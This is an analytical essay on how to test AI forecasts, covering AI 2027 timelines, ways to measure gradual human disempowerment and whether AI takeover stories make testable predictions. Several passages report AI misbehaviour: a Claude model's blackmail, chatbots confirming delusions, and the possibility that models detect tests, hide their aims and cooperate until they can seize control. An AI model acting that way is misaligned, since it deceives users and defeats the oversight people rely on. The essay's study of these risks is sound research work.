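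In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later, so accuracy on these forecasts is weak evidence about who is right on takeoff. A large part of the dispute between Lifland and more sceptical forecasters is about how much benchmark scores matter for automating real research.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If most forecasters expected too little, then *AI 2027*, which ran somewhat fast, was closer to events than many cautious forecasts.

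### The marks for the end of 2026

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed numbers to watch during 2026, including the leading company's revenue. AI 2027 has it reaching $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. If it grows at a steady rate from $18 billion at the end of 2025, it should be about $50 billion at the end of November. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about that much at the time, so the company was almost exactly on schedule. However, its revenue had barely changed in two months and may not keep up. A higher figure of $70 billion had circulated in September, but Axios later reported that it counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. By that method, OpenAI passed $55 billion three months early.

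OpenAI's valuation would have to grow fivefold from its October 2025 level in little more than a year to reach the $2.5 trillion mark. Anthropic has filed to go public, so future valuation marks may be checked against a daily market price instead of occasional private deals.

AI time horizons are well behind the predictions. A central run of the original model has AI completing tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success by the end of 2026. (A hand-built version in the newer model reaches about a year.) METR reported in November that public models manage up to 27 hours at 50% success on a new and harder set of tasks, so the 80% figure must be lower. Even at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 27 hours to 120 would take nearly eight months.

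The remaining mark is for how much AI speeds up research on AI software, which reaches 1.9 times the normal rate in the story by the end of 2026. The latest evidence puts events ahead of the story. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI and calculate that events are five months ahead of the story. They stress that speeding up overall progress by that much takes far more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

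Nineteen months had passed since publication, so being five months ahead means covering 24 months of the scenario in 19, a pace of about 1.3. In August the same group had estimated the overall pace at 0.7 to 0.9. The two figures are compatible because the August estimate averages many measures, while the 1.3 describes a single quantity at a single company. But that quantity drives all later events in the scenario.

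### From a later takeoff to an earlier one

The authors' own forecasts have moved much more than their grades:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 for the intelligence explosion | 2030 for a superhuman coder |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 for full coding automation | Early 2032 for the same |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
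| November 2026 | 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher | 2027 for the same |

The last row is for a harder milestone than the rows above it. Full coding automation means that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for code. A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers working without AI. In the November update, every author thought this would probably happen in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had inferred from the pace multiplier that takeoff would start around mid-2028.

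The grades don't seem to have driven these changes. The story has superhuman coders in March 2027, and stretching that date to fit a pace of 65% gives early 2028. That is well before Lifland's original median of 2030, so the February grade might have moved him earlier, but he had already moved later, to 2032. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had described a new forecasting model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

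The forecasts then moved earlier again, for different reasons. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier. FutureSearch attributes this to time horizons doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and to a new Anthropic model that impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an automated coder needed to be. By August, forecasts based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue all gave similar dates, which made Lifland and colleagues somewhat more confident. Within three months, METR's report overturned part of that model. Even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November.

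A result that surprising is strong evidence against the model if METR's estimate is accurate. But the estimate is uncertain, and outsiders can't check all of it because Anthropic had parts of the report redacted. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts the broad finding and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says people who needed METR's report to change their minds should have done so months before.

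Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's use in their own work. He calculates that the time horizons in *AI 2027*, at 80% success, are more than 110 times as long as those the companies observe, and that the gap with OpenAI's data grew between June and October. He identifies a real weakness of benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. His argument is less effective against METR's finding, because he has little data on Anthropic and because AI that fails at long, messy tasks could still speed up research by doing many short ones.

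The disagreement also reveals a flaw in using the pace multiplier to predict takeoff. The multiplier assumes that events will keep moving at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, but the scenario depends on progress speeding up once AI does more of the research. Measurements from 2025 were taken before that effect was supposed to be large, so they were weak evidence of how strong it would be. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that even the end of 2026 would probably be too early to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

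Scoring the whole series of forecasts will be awkward because its conditions changed. Until August 2026, only some forecasters allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Since then, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The November forecasters also called for a pause, which would void their forecasts for 2027.

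## Can gradual disempowerment be measured while it happens?

Graders of *AI 2027* could argue about whether an event came early or late, but gradual disempowerment has no event or date to check. Kulveit and colleagues also expect prosperity to hide its early stages. For example, a company that hands its accounts to AI because AI does them better looks the same today whether the scenario is right or wrong.

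*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. Nobody can observe that the loss is permanent in the year it happens, so a grader can measure only how much influence people have now and how hard it would be for them to recover what they have lost.

The scenario also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls in 2028 and people keep their influence, nobody will have tested the main claim. Deadlines should therefore depend on what AI can do. "Within ten years of AI being able to do most office work" is a better deadline than "by 2040", although it requires a test for when AI has reached that level.

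### What would count against the story?

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics, but they don't give values that would show their claims were wrong. The last column of the table below lists a suggested value for each metric.

| Metric | If the story is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Falls far below its usual 60% | Stays near 60% long after AI can do most office work |
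| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Rises | Rises, but managers still catch the bad ones |
| Spending by AI without supervision | Rises | Rises, but within limits that people set and sometimes tighten |
| Wealth of AI-heavy industries relative to those that rely on people | Rises | Stops rising, or governments tax the gains and spread them widely |
| Share of popular content that AI makes | Rises | Audiences keep choosing human work even when AI work is cheaper |
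| Relationships with AI | Become more common and deeper | People with AI companions keep as many human friends |
| Complexity of legislation | Rises until people can't follow it | Legislators understand new laws as well as old ones |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Grows | Grows, but officials still overturn its mistakes |
| Effect of democratic mechanisms on outcomes | Weakens | Elections change policy as much as they do now |

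Several entries in the last column begin with "Rises, but" or "Grows, but" because almost anyone who thinks AI is useful expects companies and governments to use it more. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI will make most of the popular content by 2035 if the disempowerment story is right, and an 85% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a reader who gave the story a 10% chance would move only to about 11% after learning that AI had reached that share.

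Superforecasters seem to have reacted this way to a similar question. McCaslin and colleagues asked whether AI would be buying goods and services autonomously on a large scale by 2030. One way to get a "yes" was for large American companies to leave an average of 10% of their purchasing to AI with no direct human involvement. The question ranked 20th out of 23 by how much superforecasters would learn from its answer about the risk of extinction. It closely resembles the metric on unsupervised spending, though superforecasters might have found it more informative about disempowerment than about extinction.

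Labour's share of GDP is a better measure because it bears directly on how much the economy still needs people's work. It also has a long record, but it fell by several points in the United States after about 2000, well before chatbots, so a further drop of a few points would prove little.

Democratic influence is the metric closest to what we want to measure, but it is also the easiest to measure badly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections still take place and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. Turnout could be high and a country's rating in *Freedom in the World* might not change, so a grader who relied on either could keep recording a healthy democracy while people lost their influence.

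### Using AI without losing influence

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises a basic objection to most of these metrics: they don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If AI writes all the code, programmers may have lost control of their software, or they may simply be getting more of what they want. A commenter on the post cites musical instruments as technology that empowers people, since a piano lets someone compose in ways that the voice alone doesn't. The commenter finds software for editing sound waves directly less empowering, even though it can produce any sound, and imagines that interfaces might increasingly be designed to suit AI instead of people.

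Letting AI decide can also be the right choice. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) points out that research since the 1950s has found that statistical predictions beat human judgement in some areas, and he thinks people should take those gains. He worries that competition will push companies and states to keep handing over decisions until no human is involved. On this view, the number of decisions AI makes matters less than whether people could still take them back.

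A grader could check this by asking whether people can override a single decision, refuse to use the system, or reverse its adoption later.

Overriding is the easiest to test. A 99% approval rate could mean that an official checks carefully and the AI system is right 99% of the time, or that the official approves recommendations without reading them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending overseers examples that they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. An official who approves nine out of ten planted errors has little real control. But an overseer may spot a mistake and do nothing for fear of legal liability, or the organisation may take months to act, as another commenter notes. The test should therefore count only the errors that somebody corrects.

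Refusal is harder to judge because people can be formally free to refuse but unable to in practice. A law firm may turn down AI tools, but it can't keep doing so if it loses its clients to cheaper rivals. A grader could check how many of the organisations that refused still exist three years later. Some will fail because refusing was a mistake, which happens with any useful technology and doesn't by itself mean that anyone has lost influence over society.

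Whether people can reverse adoption depends partly on skills. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automating routine work gives operators less practice for the emergencies they still have to handle. A hospital that wanted to drop its diagnostic AI after ten years might find that none of its younger doctors could work without it. The hospital would then depend on AI, but it could still have a good deal of control if it could switch suppliers or change how the system worked.

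The post's author also considers a formal measure of power from AI theory, roughly how well someone could achieve a wide range of possible goals from their present position. A person holding a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons would score very highly, because some sequence of presses would achieve almost anything. In practice they would be nearly helpless, because they would not know which buttons to press. The author therefore suggests also checking whether people can predict what a system will do.

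Interviews could reveal things that usage figures can't, such as whether a programmer still decides what to build. *I started with a workplace question* describes a survey of 299 employees in British organisations that had formally introduced AI. Asking the same people every year would show whether their influence was changing, but the questions would need to be specific, such as when they last rejected the AI's advice and what happened next. A large study of real conversations with AI suggests that general satisfaction is a poor guide.

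### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to avoid one of these problems, so someone who relies on GPS isn't disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Deferring to an expert doesn't automatically count either.

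A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if, for example, Claude confirmed the user's delusion about a government plot. It had severe potential to distort value judgements if the user systematically left moral questions to Claude, and severe potential to distort actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

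The most common severe problem was potential to distort reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. These rates are low, but at 0.076%, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

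Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it immediately. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something later may never return to tell Claude.

The classifier is a larger source of doubt. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

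The trend data come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell. A shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

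But the people giving feedback, or their reasons for giving it, may have changed. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though those 50 conversations are the same. Sharma and colleagues couldn't rule out such explanations, and they don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

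Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to the conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Those who seemed to have adopted a false belief were also happier than average, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. People whose actions had gone against their values were less happy, since many of them had noticed the conflict. Self-reports will therefore tend to miss losses of influence that people enjoy or don't notice.

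Situational disempowerment concerns individuals much more than society. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without it. Someone could understand that their job has gone and their vote no longer matters, and still act on their own values within the few choices left. People can also be situationally disempowered in a country where voters remain firmly in charge, for example when someone sends an ex-partner a message they later regret.

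The gap shows in the rates for different subjects. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, about 8%. The rate for software development, which made up about 40% of use, was below 1%. Yet the economic part of the story begins with changes like the replacement of programmers. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link, arguing that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, so that important work comes to express values that the people involved don't really hold. The researchers leave measuring structural disempowerment to later work.

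### Turning the slow story into a sharp event

An expert interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues imagined a warning shot by 2030, in which AI locks many people "out of control of their own destiny" in some important administrative area. It would cause significant harm, and the response would be inadequate. The researchers turned this into the "administrative disempowerment" question, one of those they produced with their conditional trees. Any row of this table is enough for a "yes":

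| Area | What AI systems must do in one country | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Keep at least 1% of the population from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year |
| Voting | Keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens of a liberal democracy from taking part | One national election |
| Movement | Restrict more than 3% of residents, through travel bans or cancelled documents | Three months |
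| Internet | Restrict legal access, in whole or in part, for more than 10% of the population | Three months |
| Housing and jobs | Legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain homes or jobs | A year |

McCaslin and colleagues gave actual figures for comparison. The United States No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016, and 3% of the population would have been about 120 times that number. About 2.5% of the American voting-age population was disenfranchised for serious crimes, which is half the threshold for voting.

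The threshold for money is easier to meet. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. If each belonged to a different person, that was about 1.2% of the population. An AI fraud filter that froze as many accounts and kept them frozen for a year could produce a "yes", even if managers, courts and ministers could all change the filter.

The finished question also omits the expert's condition that the response be inadequate. The minimum durations partly make up for this, because a competent government would usually restore people's bank accounts within a year. But the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone tried to restore them. It would also be "yes" if a government ordered an AI system to freeze its opponents' money, even though some people would then be using AI to control others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes a similar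 gap in its own measure of human agency, which runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't specify how influence is shared among people.

The question would miss most of gradual disempowerment, which could happen without anyone being locked out of anything. People could keep their accounts, passports and votes while wages dwindled and governments stopped needing their support. If an official signed every list that an AI system produced, the grader would also have to decide whether the official or the system was responsible. And the question could still resolve "no" if a country restricted 0.9% of people's savings, 4% of its voters and 2% of its travellers.

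Another expert described something closer to gradual decline: fewer friendships, more romantic chatbots, weaker democracy and less faith in institutions than in 2023. The researchers never finished that question, but they did finish one about powerful AI damaging social institutions. It required a highly capable AI system to exist and at least one sign of decline to appear. One of the signs was a net movement of two million people from democratic to autocratic rule. That is about 0.025% of the world's population, so a coup in one small country could meet this condition even if AI played no part in it.

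### Dashboards and indices

The website *Tracking AI Influence*, online in May 2026, collects indicators of gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and society, alongside recent news. Its stated subject is the influence of AI systems over important functions of society, so the objection about use and loss of influence applies to it directly. The news section needs particular caution, because news outlets report when a ministry starts using AI to assess claims but not when an official overrules the system.

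No full index of gradual disempowerment existed in May 2025. Raymond Douglas, who wrote the original paper with Kulveit and colleagues, called work on indicators "the project I most wish I could personally do", but said he was making no effort to do it. Someone would have to choose the indicators, find ways to approximate them, forecast their values and assemble a representative set, while allowing for important things that nobody can measure well. Douglas worried about how to act on an index without people merely improving the numbers, and pointed out that governments might have their own reasons to reduce human influence.

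Related projects are at an early stage. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* presents a pilot index of how vulnerable countries are to AI pushing them towards authoritarian rule. One of its five pathways is economic inequality, which includes governments depending less on broad income taxes. The index can't show whether disempowerment is under way, because a country can be vulnerable for decades without losing its democracy. AHA Labs, a small project concerned with high-stakes decisions, plans to turn patterns in how people work with AI into data that organisations can monitor.

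If a full index averaged its parts, good scores for the economy and culture could hide a collapse in politics, a weakness the Democracy Threat Index shares. Publishing the separate scores, or at least the lowest, would avoid this.

### Indicators that could move either way

An indicator is most useful if a serious rival story predicts that it will move in the opposite direction. Douglas's list of objections to gradual disempowerment supplies the material for one. People might use AI that shares their goals to fix the problems he describes, and the technology might help citizens organise more than it helps governments oppress them. Another objection is that prosperity will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. Labour's share of GDP could therefore fall in both stories, but these three indicators should separate them:

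| Indicator | Gradual disempowerment | AI strengthens human control |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in AI decisions that human overseers get corrected | Falls | Rises |
| Orders to change or withdraw an AI system that take full effect within a year | Falls | Rises |
| How often policy follows majority opinion when AI-heavy industries oppose it | Falls | Rises |

In the first test, overseers should be allowed to use their usual AI tools, because the competing hypothesis is that these tools will make them better at catching mistakes. Outsiders should write the errors and keep their difficulty constant.

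The second indicator covers orders from courts, regulators and legislatures. Its success rate could be misleadingly high, because authorities may stop giving orders they expect companies or ministries to ignore. The number of orders therefore needs to appear next to the success rate.

The third measure is the most relevant, but it can also mislead most easily. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If AI persuaded most voters to want what AI companies want, policy would serve those companies while still following majority opinion almost perfectly. Comparing the opinions of heavy and light AI users would give some warning, although people who avoid AI probably differ in other ways too.

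All three might also move for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, such as cuts to an agency's staff or a long decline in trust. A simple correction compares places that adopt AI heavily with similar places that don't:

Excess change = change among heavy adopters − change among light adopters

Suppose the share of planted errors that overseers get corrected falls from 80% to 60% in heavily automated benefits offices, and from 80% to 70% in offices with little AI. The comparison offices suggest that 10 points of the 20-point fall would probably have happened anyway, which leaves an excess change of −10 points. If each percentage is based on 400 planted errors, the standard error of the excess change is about 4.4 points, so a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. However, offices that adopt AI early may already have been getting worse, so the grader should check that both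 groups were moving in parallel before the early adopters automated.

Measuring gradual disempowerment requires a starting date, and supporters of the scenario don't agree on one. *Memetic Capture* counts the effects of social media recommendation algorithms as evidence that AI is already disempowering people through culture. If that is right, the years before chatbots are part of the process and can't serve as a baseline for politics. If the process started with chatbots, earlier polarisation and loss of trust are part of the background trend, and supporters can't also count them as early confirmation.

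## Can a story of collapse or takeover be tested before its ending?

People who lose influence slowly can still record the loss, but human extinction would leave nobody to record it. Anyone still around to grade the question "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" will have to grade it "no". A forecaster who said 0% will then get a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who said 20% will get a worse score of 0.04, whatever the true risk was. Scoring the question this way rewards forecasters for understating the risk, and betting money on it doesn't help because nobody could collect on a winning "yes". A test therefore has to use events that come before the ending, and people disagree about whether stories of AI takeover predict any.

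### Does the case for doom make predictions?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the best-known story of AI takeover makes no real predictions that could be tested before its ending. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and were answering critics who say this work will destroy the world. The story comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky was warning about AI well before the appearance of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. According to the book, AI systems trained with anything like today's methods will end up with goals alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

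Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about earlier systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares do list six kinds of bad behaviour as support for their theory, including blackmail by a Claude model, Grok's "MechaHitler" episode and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings, so they fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. They add that millions of people use AI every day and, as of November 2025, had rarely if ever caught it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give this little weight, because an AI trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals are.

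S.K., a forum user who answered the essay point by point, thinks some of the behaviour really is alien, such as the chatbot model GPT-4o's fixation on spirals. S.K. also argues that no AI could survive without people yet, so one that wanted to take over would have no reason to try.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how strong this defence is. Suppose the chance of a year passing without anyone catching a serious AI plot is 90% if the takeover story is right and 98% if it is wrong. A reader who gives the story a 10% chance would then lower that to 9.3% after a quiet year, or raise it to 36% if a plot were caught. Good behaviour therefore counts against the story, as Barnett and colleagues say, but only slightly, as S.K. says.

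Calling the theory "unfalsifiable" is too strong, because misbehaviour can support it only if good behaviour counts against it. Critics can fairly complain that its supporters didn't publish probabilities for either kind of behaviour before the six cases occurred. Barnett and colleagues didn't publish any for their theory of human drives either.

The two sides disagree about something observable. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, and in which developers find faults and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will get only one try, because methods that work on weak systems will have to work the first time on a system that could kill everyone. A grader could therefore list 20 faults that developers say they have fixed, then ask outsiders to look for them in each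 new generation of models. If the faults kept coming back as models became more capable, the case for gradual repair would be weaker.

If the faults stayed fixed, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose some support but could still say that no model had yet been strong enough to win. The test would also have to resemble ordinary use because, as S.K. points out, leading models can probably detect when someone is testing them.

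### Can the ending be easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky replies to the charge of unfalsifiability that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. An amateur playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves, but can predict losing. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a 50% chance of decaying in the next minute, so predicting whether it will is no better than guessing a coin flip. But it will almost certainly decay within an hour, because its chance of surviving that long is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

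The principle is true, but in both examples the confidence comes from a long record. Physicists learned the half-life by watching enormous numbers of atoms, and players know how strong Stockfish is because it has finished so many games. There is no such record for superintelligence. The chess example also assumes that people and AI will be opponents in a game that only one side can win, which is the point in dispute. It supports the claim that people would lose to a much smarter AI that set out to defeat them, but not the claim that an AI would set out to do so.

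A forecaster who knows the endpoint can usually predict something about the path to it. An epidemiologist who expects an outbreak to infect millions within five months also has an estimate for two months. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to point a telescope next week, but perhaps not what colour the asteroid will be. Critics can reasonably ask for the predictions that follow from a theory, but not for every detail of the years before the end. The predictions that follow from a takeover story include AI systems becoming able to recognise tests, hide their aims and run without human help.

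In some stories, even the AI systems' behaviour gives no warning, because they cooperate perfectly until the day they could win. Such a story is coherent and gives reason to worry, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it because it is hard to test. But if the evidence would look the same until the last day whether or not the story is true, its supporters can't have become sure of it by looking at evidence.

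### What if both sides expect the same events?

Another common reply is that falsifiability is relative, because an event can test a theory only against a rival that predicts something different. People who warned of doom made predictions that could be tested against the view that human-level AI was impossible this century, but far fewer that could be tested against the view that AI would become just as capable and turn out well. If two views make the same predictions about everything before the end, every earlier event has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds between them unchanged. "AI will turn out well" is then as hard to refute as "AI will kill us", so neither side can call the other unscientific for that reason.

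The argument is valid, and its premise is at least partly true. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The participants most and least worried about AI nevertheless showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators", according to a finding quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

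Short-run accuracy was also no guide to whose long-run forecasts to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* appeared, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. But the resolved questions were a weak test of skill. Many concerned slow trends or unlikely events, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple prediction of no change.

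However, two views that are equally untestable don't necessarily deserve equal confidence. If no event can distinguish them, only an argument can justify moving a reader who starts with a 10% probability of doom. Reaching 99% would take an argument as strong as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891, and falling to 0.1% would take a ratio of 111 in the other direction. An informal argument with several disputed steps rarely deserves that much weight, so the demand for predictions applies most strongly to people who are nearly certain of either view.

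### Fifty years of *The Limits to Growth*

AI takeover stories are too young to show what happens when people check a story of collapse for decades. *The Limits to Growth* is old enough. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. They built World3, a computer model that links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources, and ran it under different assumptions. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, set three of these runs against data for 1970 to 2000:

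| Run | Main assumptions | Ending | Fit with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | The relationships of 1900–1970 continue | Collapse around the middle of the 21st century | Good |
| Comprehensive technology | Almost unlimited resources, 75% recycling, much less pollution | Collapse late in the century | Poor |
| Stabilised world | New technology, two-child families, less demand for goods | No collapse | Poor |

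The three runs differed over 30 years, enough in Turner's view to show which was more likely, but they hardly differed on collapse. The technology run also collapses, so its poor fit is little evidence about whether a collapse is coming. The stabilised run assumes policies such as perfect birth control, and its poor fit mainly confirms that the world hadn't adopted them. None of the runs represents the obvious alternative, in which growth simply continues. Such a run would probably have fitted well, because even in the standard run the economy grows until the early decades of this century.

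The part of the model that produces the collapse had barely taken effect. In World3, extracting resources takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of the original resources are gone. That share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the resources are left. Data from before the halfway point can't test that climb. Resources and pollution, which together cause the collapse in the standard run, are also the hardest variables to measure. Turner had to use a wide range of estimates for the original resources and found few long records of lasting pollution.

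The comparison did refute critics' frequent claim that the book predicted collapse by 2000, because none of its scenarios did.

Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, again found that the standard run matched updated data well. Gaya Herrington then compared data available in 2019 on ten variables with four runs of the 2004 version of World3. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington reports that two runs fitted best. One starts with twice the resources of the standard run and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other is the technology run, which in the 2004 version ends in a moderate decline. The standard run, which Turner had favoured, fitted less well than both.

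Herrington couldn't tell whether the data favoured the collapse or the moderate decline, because the two runs separate clearly only after 2020. All four runs fitted the data closely. Herrington considers this evidence of World3's accuracy, but it gives little help in choosing between the runs. The modellers had also updated World3 for the 2004 book, so only about 15 years of the data came after the update.

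Both of the best-fitting runs show growth in industry and farming stopping, and Herrington concludes that economic growth will probably stop within two decades. That conclusion depends on which runs were compared, since none of the four represents the view that growth will continue.

A grader can work out in advance whether a comparison of this kind is worth making. Let d be the gap between two runs on some quantity at the time of checking, and σ the typical error in matching the model to the data. If the errors follow a bell curve, the typical likelihood ratio in favour of the correct run (its geometric mean) is:

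exp(d² / 2σ²)

If two scenarios' predictions differ by half the typical error, the likelihood ratio is 1.13, so the check barely helps tell them apart. If they differ by three times the error, the ratio is 90. Before 2020, Herrington's two leading runs differed very little on several variables, so more of the same data would have added little.

The original standard run now faces a much harder test, because in it welfare levels off around 2020 and collapse starts around 2030. The share of industrial capital that goes into extracting resources could give an earlier sign, since it ought to climb before output falls.

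### The bet on metal prices

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine, held a view similar to the standard run. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would make resources more plentiful, and in 1980 he offered to bet that any raw material Ehrlich chose would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked a notional $1,000 basket made up of $200 each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. After ten years, Simon would pay the difference if the basket's price had risen, allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay if it had fallen.

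All five metals became cheaper in real terms, although the world's population grew by more than 800 million. The basket lost about 58% of its real value, so Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990.

The terms were admirably clear, but the result depended heavily on the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980, a recession followed, and a cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Economists who later reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60% of them. He would have won easily between 2000 and 2010, when China's industrialisation drove metal prices up. (The periods overlap, so the century contains only about ten independent decades, and 60% could be luck too.)

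Suppose a price rise in any decade had an 80% chance under Ehrlich's theory and a 50% chance under Simon's. A fall would then favour Simon's theory by 2.5 to 1, enough to move an undecided reader to 71% confidence in it. The fall would be useful evidence about scarcity, but much weaker evidence about whether civilisation is heading for collapse. Prices reflect what people expect over the next few years, and they don't include the cost of damage that nobody pays for, such as pollution. In the model's pollution-driven collapse, metals could stay cheap until farming failed.

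Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a better measure. In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare, such as life expectancy. He compared their offer to betting on the condition of a running track instead of the athletes' speed. Each side preferred measures that were likely to support its own story.

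### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had a similar problem when they tried to bet on takeoff. Yudkowsky expected AI to overtake people abruptly, while Christiano expected a more continuous process in which the economy would visibly speed up first. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes the result of their attempt in November 2021 to find a test.

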